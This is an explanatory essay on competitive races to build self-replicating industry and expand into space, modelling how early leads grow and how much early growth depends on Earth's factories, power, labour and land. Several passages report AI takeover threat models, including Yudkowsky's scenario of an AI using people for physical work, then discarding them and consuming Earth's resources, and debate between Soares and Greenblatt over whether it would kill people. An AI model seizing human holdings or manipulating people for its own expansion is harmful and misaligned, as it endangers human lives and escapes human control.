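# Why human-held resources on Earth may matter most at the start of a race to expand into space

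## What is an expansion race, and what do humans hold when it begins?

An expansion race is a competition between agents to grow industry and claim unowned resources, first on Earth and then in space. The agents (racers) could be firms, states, AI systems acting on their own behalf, or coalitions of these. They compete for the rest of the solar system and the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach, given cosmic expansion and the speed of light. But every racer starts on Earth, and humans own or depend on much of it.

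No such race is under way. AI companies compete with each other, and states and firms launch rockets, but the race would depend on machines that can build an industry in space without people, and nobody has such machines. There are no past cases to study, so the evidence consists of physics, models of growth and of competition, and a good deal of informal argument.

A race could happen even if none of the racers wanted one. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Roughly, those who spread fastest end up there, whatever everybody else would have preferred. Hanson was writing about interstellar colonisation, where selection could act over many rounds of settlement. Closer to home, the pressure would have to come from rivalry, because a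 racer that chooses to grow slowly shrinks relative to the others. Racers who could make binding agreements might escape this pressure, and a single racer with no rivals wouldn't face it.

### Growth without workers

Self-replicating industry means machines and factories that can build more of themselves with little or no human labour. Living things reproduce themselves, but no factory does yet, because people still do much of the mining, building and repair that a new factory needs.

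The doubling time of an industry is the time it takes to double in size. A factory complex that starts at one megawatt and doubles every year will run on eight megawatts after three years and 1,024 after ten, about the output of a large power station. The last doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier doublings combined, so the complex looks unimpressive for most of its history.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to *The industrial explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double in roughly one year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do.) Binder explains the method in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder starts with US government tables of what each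 of 398 sectors buys from the others, adds how much equipment each sector needs and how fast that equipment wears out, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Binder calls this the Von Neumann growth rate. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

This calculation is better than a guess because it is about real industries. It is also close to a ceiling for current production methods, since it treats labour as free and leaves nothing for consumption. Binder discussed the work with Fin Moorhouse (2026) in the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked, rightly it seems, that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Whether anybody would reinvest everything depends on how strongly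 the racers compete, and Forethought's summary of the interview lists why competition makes low-growth restraint unstable as one of its topics.

### From human energy use to the whole Sun

Energy is the easiest way to compare what racers start with and what they could eventually get. Three quantities matter here.

| Quantity | Power in watts | Multiple of the row above | Doublings from the row above |
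|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | – | – |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | about 13 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | about 2.2 billion | about 31 |

The first figure comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (10¹⁸ joules each). Averaged over the year, that is about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. This counts all the energy that goes into the system, about two thirds of which escapes as waste heat.

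The other two rest on the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). The resolution gives the Sun's output directly. For Earth it gives the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre, and a radius of 6.378 million metres. Earth catches as much light as a flat disc of that radius:

π × (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W

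NASA reports from recent satellite missions that sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, before clouds and ice reflect any of it.

To use anything like the bottom row, a racer would need a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. A swarm requires no new physics, but only self-replicating industry could plausibly manufacture that many collectors, and published estimates suggest that building them would take decades.

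The table shows that Earth can be a tiny part of what a racer ends up with and still account for much of the time the race takes. All the sunlight falling on Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. But growing from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, and the first 13 come before industry uses as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. If the doubling time is constant, those 13 take around 30 percent of the total time. (The middle row is only a yardstick, since a racer could move into space long before using that much power on Earth, and probably would.) A racer that starts with one percent of human energy use, rather than all of it, needs between six and seven extra doublings.

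### What humans hold

Human holdings are the land, energy, materials, factories and living environment on Earth that humans own or depend on. They overlap with the base a racer needs at the start, which is the industry, energy and materials it commands at a given moment. A state or large firm that joins the race already owns some of these holdings, but an AI system with no property of its own would have to buy, rent, borrow or seize them.

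Working industry is the part of what humans hold that is useful immediately. Power stations, mines, chip plants and ports already exist on Earth, and space has nothing comparable. Much of this industry can only ever be used on Earth. Fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and a coal plant is useless in orbit. It can still help a racer by supporting what they build on Earth first.

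Human labour would also matter, at least for a while. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers better and moving more of them into manual jobs, before robots take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects AI to depend on people for a much shorter time. In a 2023 interview with the podcast *Bankless*, published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he said that an AI which began with only an internet connection would probably get people to do physical work for it at first. It would then use them to build very small and fast factories, after which it would no longer need them. A racer would therefore have reason to keep human workers and their supply chains intact for much longer in the first scenario than in Yudkowsky's.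 The first scenario relies on technology that mostly exists, while Yudkowsky's depends on an AI inventing manufacturing technology that humans lack.

A racer can take over a power station and keep it running without hurting anyone, but it can't do the same with the living environment. Most of the sunlight in the table's middle row falls on oceans, forests and fields, where it grows food and keeps the climate stable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give examples of other uses in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers, and it could turn the planet's matter into probes, but people would not survive either.

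### Two claims to test

In the *Bankless* interview, Yudkowsky briefly stated the idea that all this gives a racer an edge. Ryan Sean Adams, one of the hosts, asked why an AI couldn't just go somewhere more interesting and leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky replied that it could if it wanted to, but that otherwise "there is some initial early advantage" in consuming the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface on the way out, because the AI gets to colonise the universe "slightly earlier".

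The word "slightly" is a real concession, and the remark doesn't mention a rival. Neither does the later version by Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that refusing to use up the Earth would cause a delay, and that delay matters because galaxies keep slipping out of reach. A lone AI that delayed briefly would then lose only a small fraction of what it could have had. With a rival, the same delay might lose a racer everything the rival reaches first, or very little if the rival's lead never grows. How much the "early advantage" matters therefore depends on how the race works.

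This gives two claims to test. The first is that Earth's resources matter most early, because all later growth starts from them. The second is that they matter less once racers can use resources in space. If both are true, most of the pressure on human holdings would come early, while Earth still supplies most of a racer's energy, materials and industry.

Either claim could be true without the other. If early growth turned out to be limited mainly by something humans don't hold, such as designs that only the racer has, the first claim would be weak even if space later made Earth unimportant. A racer could also lose interest in Earth's factories and still endanger the planet's environment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a Dyson swarm would by default leave little sunlight for Earth.

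Neither claim implies that a racer would take anything by force. A racer might find it cheaper to buy what it needs, or it might care about people. Writers disagree about how an AI that had seized power would behave. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, while Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, finds it implausible that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely.

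### Head start, larger base, and the power to exclude

People often say that whoever is "ahead" will win. Being ahead can mean having a head start, having a larger base, or being able to keep others out.

A head start and a larger base are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect. If two racers both double every year, one that begins a year earlier with the same base will always be twice as large as the other, and so will one that begins on the same day with twice the base. But if both double every month, a year's head start makes a racer 4,096 times as large as the other, because it has doubled twelve more times, while twice the base still makes it only twice as large. Human holdings add directly to a racer's base, but they give it a head start only if they let it begin sooner.

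Neither one lets a racer exclude others. If a racer stays twice as large as its only rival, it has two thirds of the total and the rival keeps the other third. To get more, the larger racer has to grow faster than its rival, occupy what the rival needs, block its launches, or use force. The phrase "first-mover advantage", meaning a lasting gain from acting first, covers compounding, exclusive claims and blocking, so anyone who relies on it in an argument needs to specify which they mean.

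*Space races* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) presents a formal model of a race for the universe that treats resources, a head start and the power to exclude others separately. In the simplest case, two groups set out from the same place at the same time, and the group with more resources takes everything because it can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its surplus to make them faster. If one group leaves later, its ships can still arrive first if they are faster and the journey is long enough. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources cannot be taken, because a technologically mature owner could destroy them rather than hand them over, which would leave an invader with a net loss.

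That last assumption is reasonable between equals far from home, but much less so at the start of a race on Earth. Almost everything valuable on Earth already belongs to someone, but today's owners can't convert matter into energy at will, and they would be threatening to destroy what keeps them alive.

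## When does a small early gain grow into a large one?

Suppose a racer gets hold of some extra mines and power stations early on, and ends up ten percent larger than its closest rival. Forty doublings later that advantage might be irrelevant, or it might have grown into control of nearly everything. It depends on how a racer's growth changes with its size. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k xᵖ

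Here x is the size of the racer's base, t is time, and k measures how effectively the racer turns its base into more base. The exponent p determines how growth depends on size. A racer with twice the base adds twice as much each month if p is 1, less than twice as much if p is below 1, and more than twice as much if p is above 1.

### What happens to a ten percent lead

Take two racers of sizes 1.0 and 1.1, both with k = 1. The table gives the size of the larger racer divided by the size of the smaller one. (The unit of time is arbitrary.)

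| Time | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 11 |

When p is ½, the larger racer's lead shrinks in percentage terms. This could happen if growth depends on something that gets harder to find, such as rich ore or good sites for power stations, so that each doubling takes longer than the one before. The square roots of the two racers' sizes then rise at the same constant rate. By time 10 the racers have reached 36 and 36.6. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.6, but the larger racer is now less than two percent ahead.

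When p is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between the racers never changes. After ten doublings, they have grown to 1,024 and 1,126. The gap is about a thousand times what it was, but the larger racer still has 52.4 percent of the total. Ordinary compounding preserves a relative lead without enlarging it, so a racer that wants a larger share has to get it some other way. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year is for current production methods, so by itself it describes this case.

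When p is above 1, growth is superexponential and the lead explodes. Tom Davidson uses the case p = 2 in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). With Y for output and Y₀ for its starting value, the solution is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

At time 0.8 the smaller racer has reached 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and the larger one 1.1/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 9.2. At time 0.9 they are at 10 and 110. At about 0.909 the equation makes the larger racer infinitely large while the smaller one is still at 11. Nothing physical can become infinitely large, so the equation must stop applying before then.

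Still, a lead can become enormous quickly under this law. If the larger racer starts at size a and the smaller at size b, the smaller one has grown by a factor of only a/(a − b) when the larger one's size goes to infinity. For a one percent lead, that factor is 101, or fewer than seven doublings. By comparison, growing from humanity's current energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings.

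### Starting size against speed

Real racers would also differ in k, because some would have better designs or management. How much the starting base matters then depends even more on p.

With exponential growth, a difference in speed eventually outweighs any difference in size. If one racer has twice the base and doubles every 12 months, a rival that doubles every 11 months catches up after 11 years. Either racer takes about that long to grow a thousandfold, so the rival has plenty of time to win a race that lasts 44 doublings. With p = 2, size and speed count equally, so a rival with a ten percent smaller base falls further behind unless it is at least 11 percent more effective. With p = ½, the starting base has no lasting effect, and a racer that is twice as effective eventually becomes four times as large as its rival.

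Biologists have used the same equation to study how life might have begun. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) describes its use for molecules that copy themselves, and credits the idea to Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith. When p is below 1, every type of molecule keeps some share of the population ("survival of everybody"). Exponential growth (p = 1) gives survival of the fittest, and p above 1 gives "survival of the common", where being numerous at the start matters most. Most of the artificial molecules that chemists have studied grow with p near ½, because finished copies get in the way of further copying.

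A possible example of a lasting early win is the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each one helps the next to replicate. According to *Hypercycle*, once one ring has won, even a more efficient one is very unlikely to replace it.

The reassuring result for p below 1 depends on an unrealistic feature of the simple equation. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, point out that the equation makes any very rare type grow almost infinitely fast relative to its numbers, so no type can ever die out. When they modelled how the molecules actually pair up and separate, this artefact disappeared, and only a limited number of types could coexist. If one type grew exponentially while the others didn't, any increase in the total population went entirely to that type, even when it copied itself more slowly than the others.

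The mathematical point carries over from molecules to racers. A p below 1 makes leads fade only if it applies to every racer. A racer that escapes the bottleneck slowing the others can take all the new room for growth.

### Exchanging size for time

The previous section noted that a larger base and a head start can have the same effect. For exponential growth there is an exact exchange rate between them. A racer with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) in a time τ. To grow by a fraction s it therefore needs

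τ = T log₂(1 + s)

A base larger by s is equivalent to this head start. Davidson notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so the table includes that doubling time and two much shorter ones.

| Extra base | Worth at a 30-year doubling time | At one year | At 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 5 days | 10 hours |
| 10% | 4 years | 50 days | 4 days |
| 100% | 30 years | 1 year | 30 days |

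The same extra base is worth much less time when growth is fast, and a given head start is worth much more size.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, confused these two kinds of lead in an earlier argument and corrected himself in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination.) He compares racers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it will still be three seconds ahead at full speed, but the distance between them will be much greater.

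The growth law works the same way. Two racers with the same k and p follow the same curve, one behind the other, so the time between them stays constant for any p. The ratio of their sizes changes because the curve gets steeper or flatter.

So base acquired early, while growth is still slow, can be worth far more than it seems. Suppose p is 2 and the smaller racer starts with a doubling time of one year. Its rival's ten percent lead is worth about 48 days of growth (slightly less than in the table, because growth is already speeding up). If doubling times shrink to 30 days and stay there, those 48 days become a threefold lead. If they shrink to a week, the lead is more than a hundredfold. Once doubling times stop shrinking, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. The final size of a lead therefore depends heavily on how far doubling times can fall, which nobody knows. Davidson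 finds it plausible that at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

All this assumes that racers speed up because of their own growth. They might instead speed up together because everyone gets the same improved robots at the same time. In that case the larger racer stays ten percent larger, and its lead in time shrinks from 50 days to 4.

Kokotajlo makes this point about ideas. A leading AI project that discovers only ten percent of its new ideas and gets the rest from public research is like a front car that gets most of its acceleration from a wind blowing on both cars. The car's lead in distance grows slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through very rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.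 Keeping the lead would be easier for a project that did a large share of the world's research itself.

### Separate ceilings and shared pools

No racer can grow forever, and what stops the growth also determines whether the lead survives.

Suppose first that each racer has its own ceiling of 100, and that p is 2. The larger racer reaches its ceiling when the smaller one is at about 10. It then stops growing, and the smaller racer catches up 0.09 time units later. From then on they are equal. A ceiling on technology could work like this, because one racer reaching the limits set by physics doesn't prevent the other from reaching them too.

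Now suppose that both racers draw on a shared pool of 120 units, and that neither can take what the other has claimed. With exponential growth they end up with about 63 and 57, so the leader keeps its original ten percent lead. With p = 2 they end up with 110 and 10. In either case, the lead stays the same once the pool runs out because there is nothing left to claim.

Davidson expects that a country with a large technological lead would eventually reach the limits of technology, and that others would then catch up unless it had already used its lead to claim the solar system's resources. Growth could also reach limits much earlier. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, says in a technical note on its growth model that self-reproducing machines make a large takeoff possible, but that the size of the takeoff also depends on investment, wear, and whether land, energy or materials run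 short.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's essay applies this mathematics to states. He thinks a state could gain a decisive advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone, and he calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument.

Davidson argues that today's economies are short of workers and can't manufacture more, but that with AGI and capable robots they could. More output would then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Machines that only built more machines would give exponential growth, but a larger economy can also do more research and improve the machines, which could push p above 1 and make growth faster than exponential. If each country's growth then depends on its own size, the largest one grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI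 to speed up growth very much, and he says he holds his conclusions lightly. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to stop the leader.

He then considers several objections, three of which bear on how leads grow.

When countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could form a bloc three times as large. With p = 2, that bloc's output would grow without limit by the time US output had grown by only half. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country needs more than 50 percent of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

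He thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the United States' share to about 70 percent. A single precedent is weak evidence, and Britain had more room to rise because it started from a small share. He also mentions an alternative that requires less change, in which the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, act as a bloc.

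Even a country with 60 percent of world output can't make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other specialised suppliers, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent much of what they know. Davidson replies that a break would hurt everybody. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or separate from the others gradually so that its output never fell. And if the economy doubles every year or faster, losing a few weeks of growth would matter little compared with gaining permanent dominance.

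This reply is fairly convincing about money but less so about time. Recreating a supply chain takes time, however much money a racer has. By the exchange rate above, with a 30-day doubling time, a racer that stalls for two months while its rivals keep growing falls behind them by a factor of four. Davidson's leader can avoid losing ground in a break only if the break slows its rivals by about as much.

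Davidson finds **diffusion** the most serious objection. Countries that are behind can copy technology, which is easier than inventing it. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies have also found it hard to keep their methods secret. Davidson's examples are the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which built on techniques from American companies, and OpenAI's o1, which became much easier to reproduce after OpenAI announced it and published a graph of its performance.

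He also argues that a country leading in AI would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would still be abroad. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. The leading country's government could ban such sales, but only by giving up a lot of revenue.

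Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might do it too.

A company would find secrecy easier, since it can decide centrally what to sell, but it would start small. Davidson considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company has to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world (2⁹ = 512). He originally thought growth this fast was unlikely directly after AGI, but later said it was more plausible if AI had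 first greatly improved its own software.

### How fast does copying have to be?

We can use the growth law to compare how fast a lead widens with how fast diffusion shrinks it. With p = 2, a small lead widens each year by roughly the same percentage as the economy grows. At three percent growth, a ten percent lead becomes a 10.3 percent lead after a year. If copying removes 15 percent of the lead each year, it shrinks the lead much faster than growth widens it. But the lead would still grow if the economy grew by 100 percent a year and copying were no faster.

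So it matters a lot whether copying speeds up along with everything else. Human engineers would take apart an unfamiliar robot about as fast as they do now, and by the time they understood it the leader would have moved on. Followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's could probably copy almost as fast as the leader invents. Diffusion therefore protects a close second much better than it protects a racer with no advanced AI of its own.

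History is consistent with this. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in a summary of its report *Decisive Economic Advantage* that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. But it was mainly other industrial countries that benefited. Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is now about 25 times, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

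The essay models what would happen if poor countries automated their economies the same way as rich ones, but ten years later. A fixed delay produces a growing gap while the leaders are accelerating, just as cyclists a few seconds apart spread out when they reach a downhill stretch. In the central scenario, after 25 years, average incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. If growth then remains high everywhere, the gap stays constant, but if the boost to growth is temporary, the gap closes.

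Even the assumption that follower countries are a fixed number of years behind may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, objected that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions. The essay concedes that the assumption is probably too generous.

### Simulating temporary and lasting leads

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the full RAND report, combines diffusion and self-reinforcement in one model of two blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI adoption and computing hardware, and the resulting gap in income. It measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so a constant gap corresponds to exponential growth at equal rates, a shrinking gap to p below 1, and a widening gap to p above 1.

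The leader first gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. If hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens next:

change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λ_z × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Each λ term is the rate at which one gap grows by itself, and is negative if that gap tends to close. β measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Even if both λ terms are negative, the lead grows whenever βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, if each gap shrinks by itself at 20 percent a year, λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows without limit, even though followers keep copying.

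Since nobody knows the real values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 20 percent of them. In another 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. In the remaining runs the blocs were diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent ahead in year 20.

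These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range from which Sytsma drew λₓ, −0.30 to +0.50. In about five eighths of the runs λₓ was positive, meaning that better AI directly accelerated the development of still better AI, and in this model that alone guarantees divergence. The upper limit of +0.50 depends on assumptions about how much of a software speed-up would fail to spread to the follower. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λₓ. Only 82 runs reached that gap without one, roughly one in eighteen of the runs where technology gaps tended to close. The simulations mostly show that whether λₓ is positive matters more than anything else in the model. There is no historical precedent for a positive value, and Sytsma says that the feedbacks measured by β and ρ have no precedent either.

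Whether a lead lasted depended on the feedbacks, not on the length of the head start. About the same share of runs converged after a head start of 3 months as after one of 24. A longer head start did make large gaps after 20 years more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46 to 62 percent.

Followers could still limit some of these leads. Sytsma also simulated a package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware. The measures began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the cases with a negative λₓ, but in only six percent of those with a positive one. Acting before the gap reached fivefold generally worked better.

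The model leaves out a lot, including explicit trade between the blocs. It also assumes that the catch-up effect is equally strong however far behind the follower is. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

The 82 exceptions are in some ways the most relevant runs for a race to build industry. In 80 of them, the lead grew because the leader spent income on hardware, which let it use more AI, learn more from using it, and earn more income. A larger physical base could turn into a lasting lead in this way without any self-improving AI. This was rare in the simulations, but Sytsma set the strength of reinvestment to match annual spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure. Racers that reinvested nearly everything they produced would be far outside that range,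 and their leads would probably grow this way much more often.

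## How much does early growth depend on what humans hold on Earth?

A larger base helps a racer only if the racer can use what's in it and can't quickly get the same things some other way. A racer with good robots could copy a factory once it had a first one, and it could find empty land, though without power lines. Some human holdings are much easier for a racer to do without than others, so it makes sense to consider each kind separately.

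### Factories and skilled labour

*The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. A racer needs people less at each stage than at the one before.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. The estimated tenfold rise in output comes from multiplying three rough guesses: individual workers become about twice as productive, organisations run about three times better, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over the office jobs. Workers might wear phones or sensors so that an AI could watch what they do and advise them. None of this requires new machines, so it could happen quickly, but it depends on existing workers and workplaces. A racer that can't get their cooperation loses the whole gain, a little over three doublings of output.

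In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology the number of robots could double about once a year. One of their two methods compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their physical capital, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double in number. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

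The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer does about $240,000 of work a year, so it earns back its cost in five months. That is too optimistic, because today's price assumes that the factory already exists and can spread its own cost over many years. If robots double every year, their makers soon need new factories, and these have to pay for themselves in about one year instead of, say, ten. Together with the extra cost of building in a hurry, this raises the estimate to between one and two years. (Cheap AI labour then brings it back down to about one.)

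The correction shows roughly how much existing factories help a racer. While a racer can convert plants that people have already built, it can double its number of robots considerably faster than one that has to build its own plants first. This advantage lasts until it has filled all the existing plants.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things at the atomic scale. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. On this basis, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest plausible doubling time for industry is days or weeks. Nobody knows whether machines capable of rebuilding a whole economy could double as fast as fruit flies. A racer that somehow began at this stage would have little use for human factories, which is essentially Yudkowsky's scenario.

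When Binder modelled the transition from today's economy, machine tools were scarce at first, and overall production took several years to double even though the automated part grew rapidly. Robot builders would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and factories might employ more people during the boom. Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do one task in 20. Production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one.

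This is reassuring for a racer that has the workers. But if nobody will work for an AI system, a single task it can't automate could stop its growth altogether, so skilled labour is worth most to the kind of racer that is least able to get it.

Davidson's essay for Forethought includes an example of a company outgrowing the world, which helps to estimate the value of all these physical assets together. The company starts with $1 trillion of capital against everyone else's $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month and everyone else's did not grow, it would overtake them in nine months. At one doubling a year, this would take nearly nine years. Gaining the use of $40 trillion, a tenth of what everyone else has, would save the company more than five doublings. It couldn't buy that much quickly. Davidson notes that even $1 trillion a year is more than the US government spends on physical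 capital, though he asks whether AI companies might buy most of the world's physical capital over time.

A head start of five doublings saves five years for a racer that doubles its capital every year, but only five weeks for one that doubles it every week. Human factories are therefore most tempting to a racer whose own machines are still mediocre. These factories also go out of date. Binder notes that current production methods suit human workers and fit robots poorly, and the interview with Moorhouse explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. A bridge built to last a century uses steel that could have gone into the next doubling. Even so, a racer that starts with 40 times its rival's capital keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate.

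### Electricity, and permission to use it

There is some evidence about power, because AI companies are already trying to expand faster than the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3 percent of human energy use. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects that year, and the IEA expects that spending to rise by 75 percent in 2026. Even so, it projects that data centres will take until 2030 to double their electricity use.

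A well-funded industry that uses a tiny part of the world's energy is already running into shortages, which the IEA lists as grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and the fast memory that AI chips need. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the projects stuck in connection queues worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts, counting renewables and storage as well as large users such as data centres. It also estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. Much of the delay therefore comes from procedures, which people can change, rather than from a lack of wires.

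Plans for AI data centres are still growing. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak electricity demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times.

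A company can try to avoid the grid by building its own power station, and many American developers plan to do this with gas. Only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. Because a data centre needs uninterrupted power and its demand swings sharply, the IEA calculates that a reliable private supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre will use. Because turbines are scarce, the IEA also doubts that building private power stations at scale is faster than connecting to the grid.

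Companies also need consent from the people who live nearby, or at least from those people's government. The IEA describes public acceptance as a growing problem, with communities resisting data centres over electricity prices and environmental damage. Such delays matter more as growth speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that accelerating technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't accelerate with it. A two-year wait for permission is a nuisance to a company today, but it would leave a racer that could double every year at a quarter of the size it could have been.

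Each community may still have little bargaining power. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the next one, and that some country would always allow them. Owners could delay a racer for a long time if they acted together, but owners acting separately would mostly just determine where it builds.

All of this evidence comes from companies that obey the law and buy their equipment from human suppliers. Robots that built power stations would remove some of the shortages, but not immediately. Binder estimates that even if AI could do all human work, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Existing power stations would be hard to replace during those years.

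### Ores, land and open sea

Ores look much less important. Mining is only about one percent of output in Binder's fully automated economy, so minerals could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Davidson and Hadshar agree in *The industrial explosion*, partly because earlier predictions that a shortage of some essential material would end growth have often been wrong. They add that the human body is proof that very capable machines can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

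These arguments are good for the long run but weaker for the first few years, because new mines often take more than a decade to open and past economies had decades to find substitutes. A racer that wanted to double its copper supply in a year would have to start with mines that someone already operates.

Fuel is a partial exception. According to Binder, cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times larger, while coal and gas would last much longer. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. If that is right, burning the coal and gas that humans own could make early growth nearly twice as fast, but it would also harm the climate.

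Land matters mainly because solar power needs so much of it. Averaged over day and night and over the whole planet, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the surface. Panels that convert 20 percent of this deliver 37 watts. To match all current human energy use, they would have to cover about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. The Sahara is about 18 times as large, so a racer could get through four doublings on desert that few people live in. (Electricity also does more useful work than the same amount of energy in coal, which would stretch this further.)

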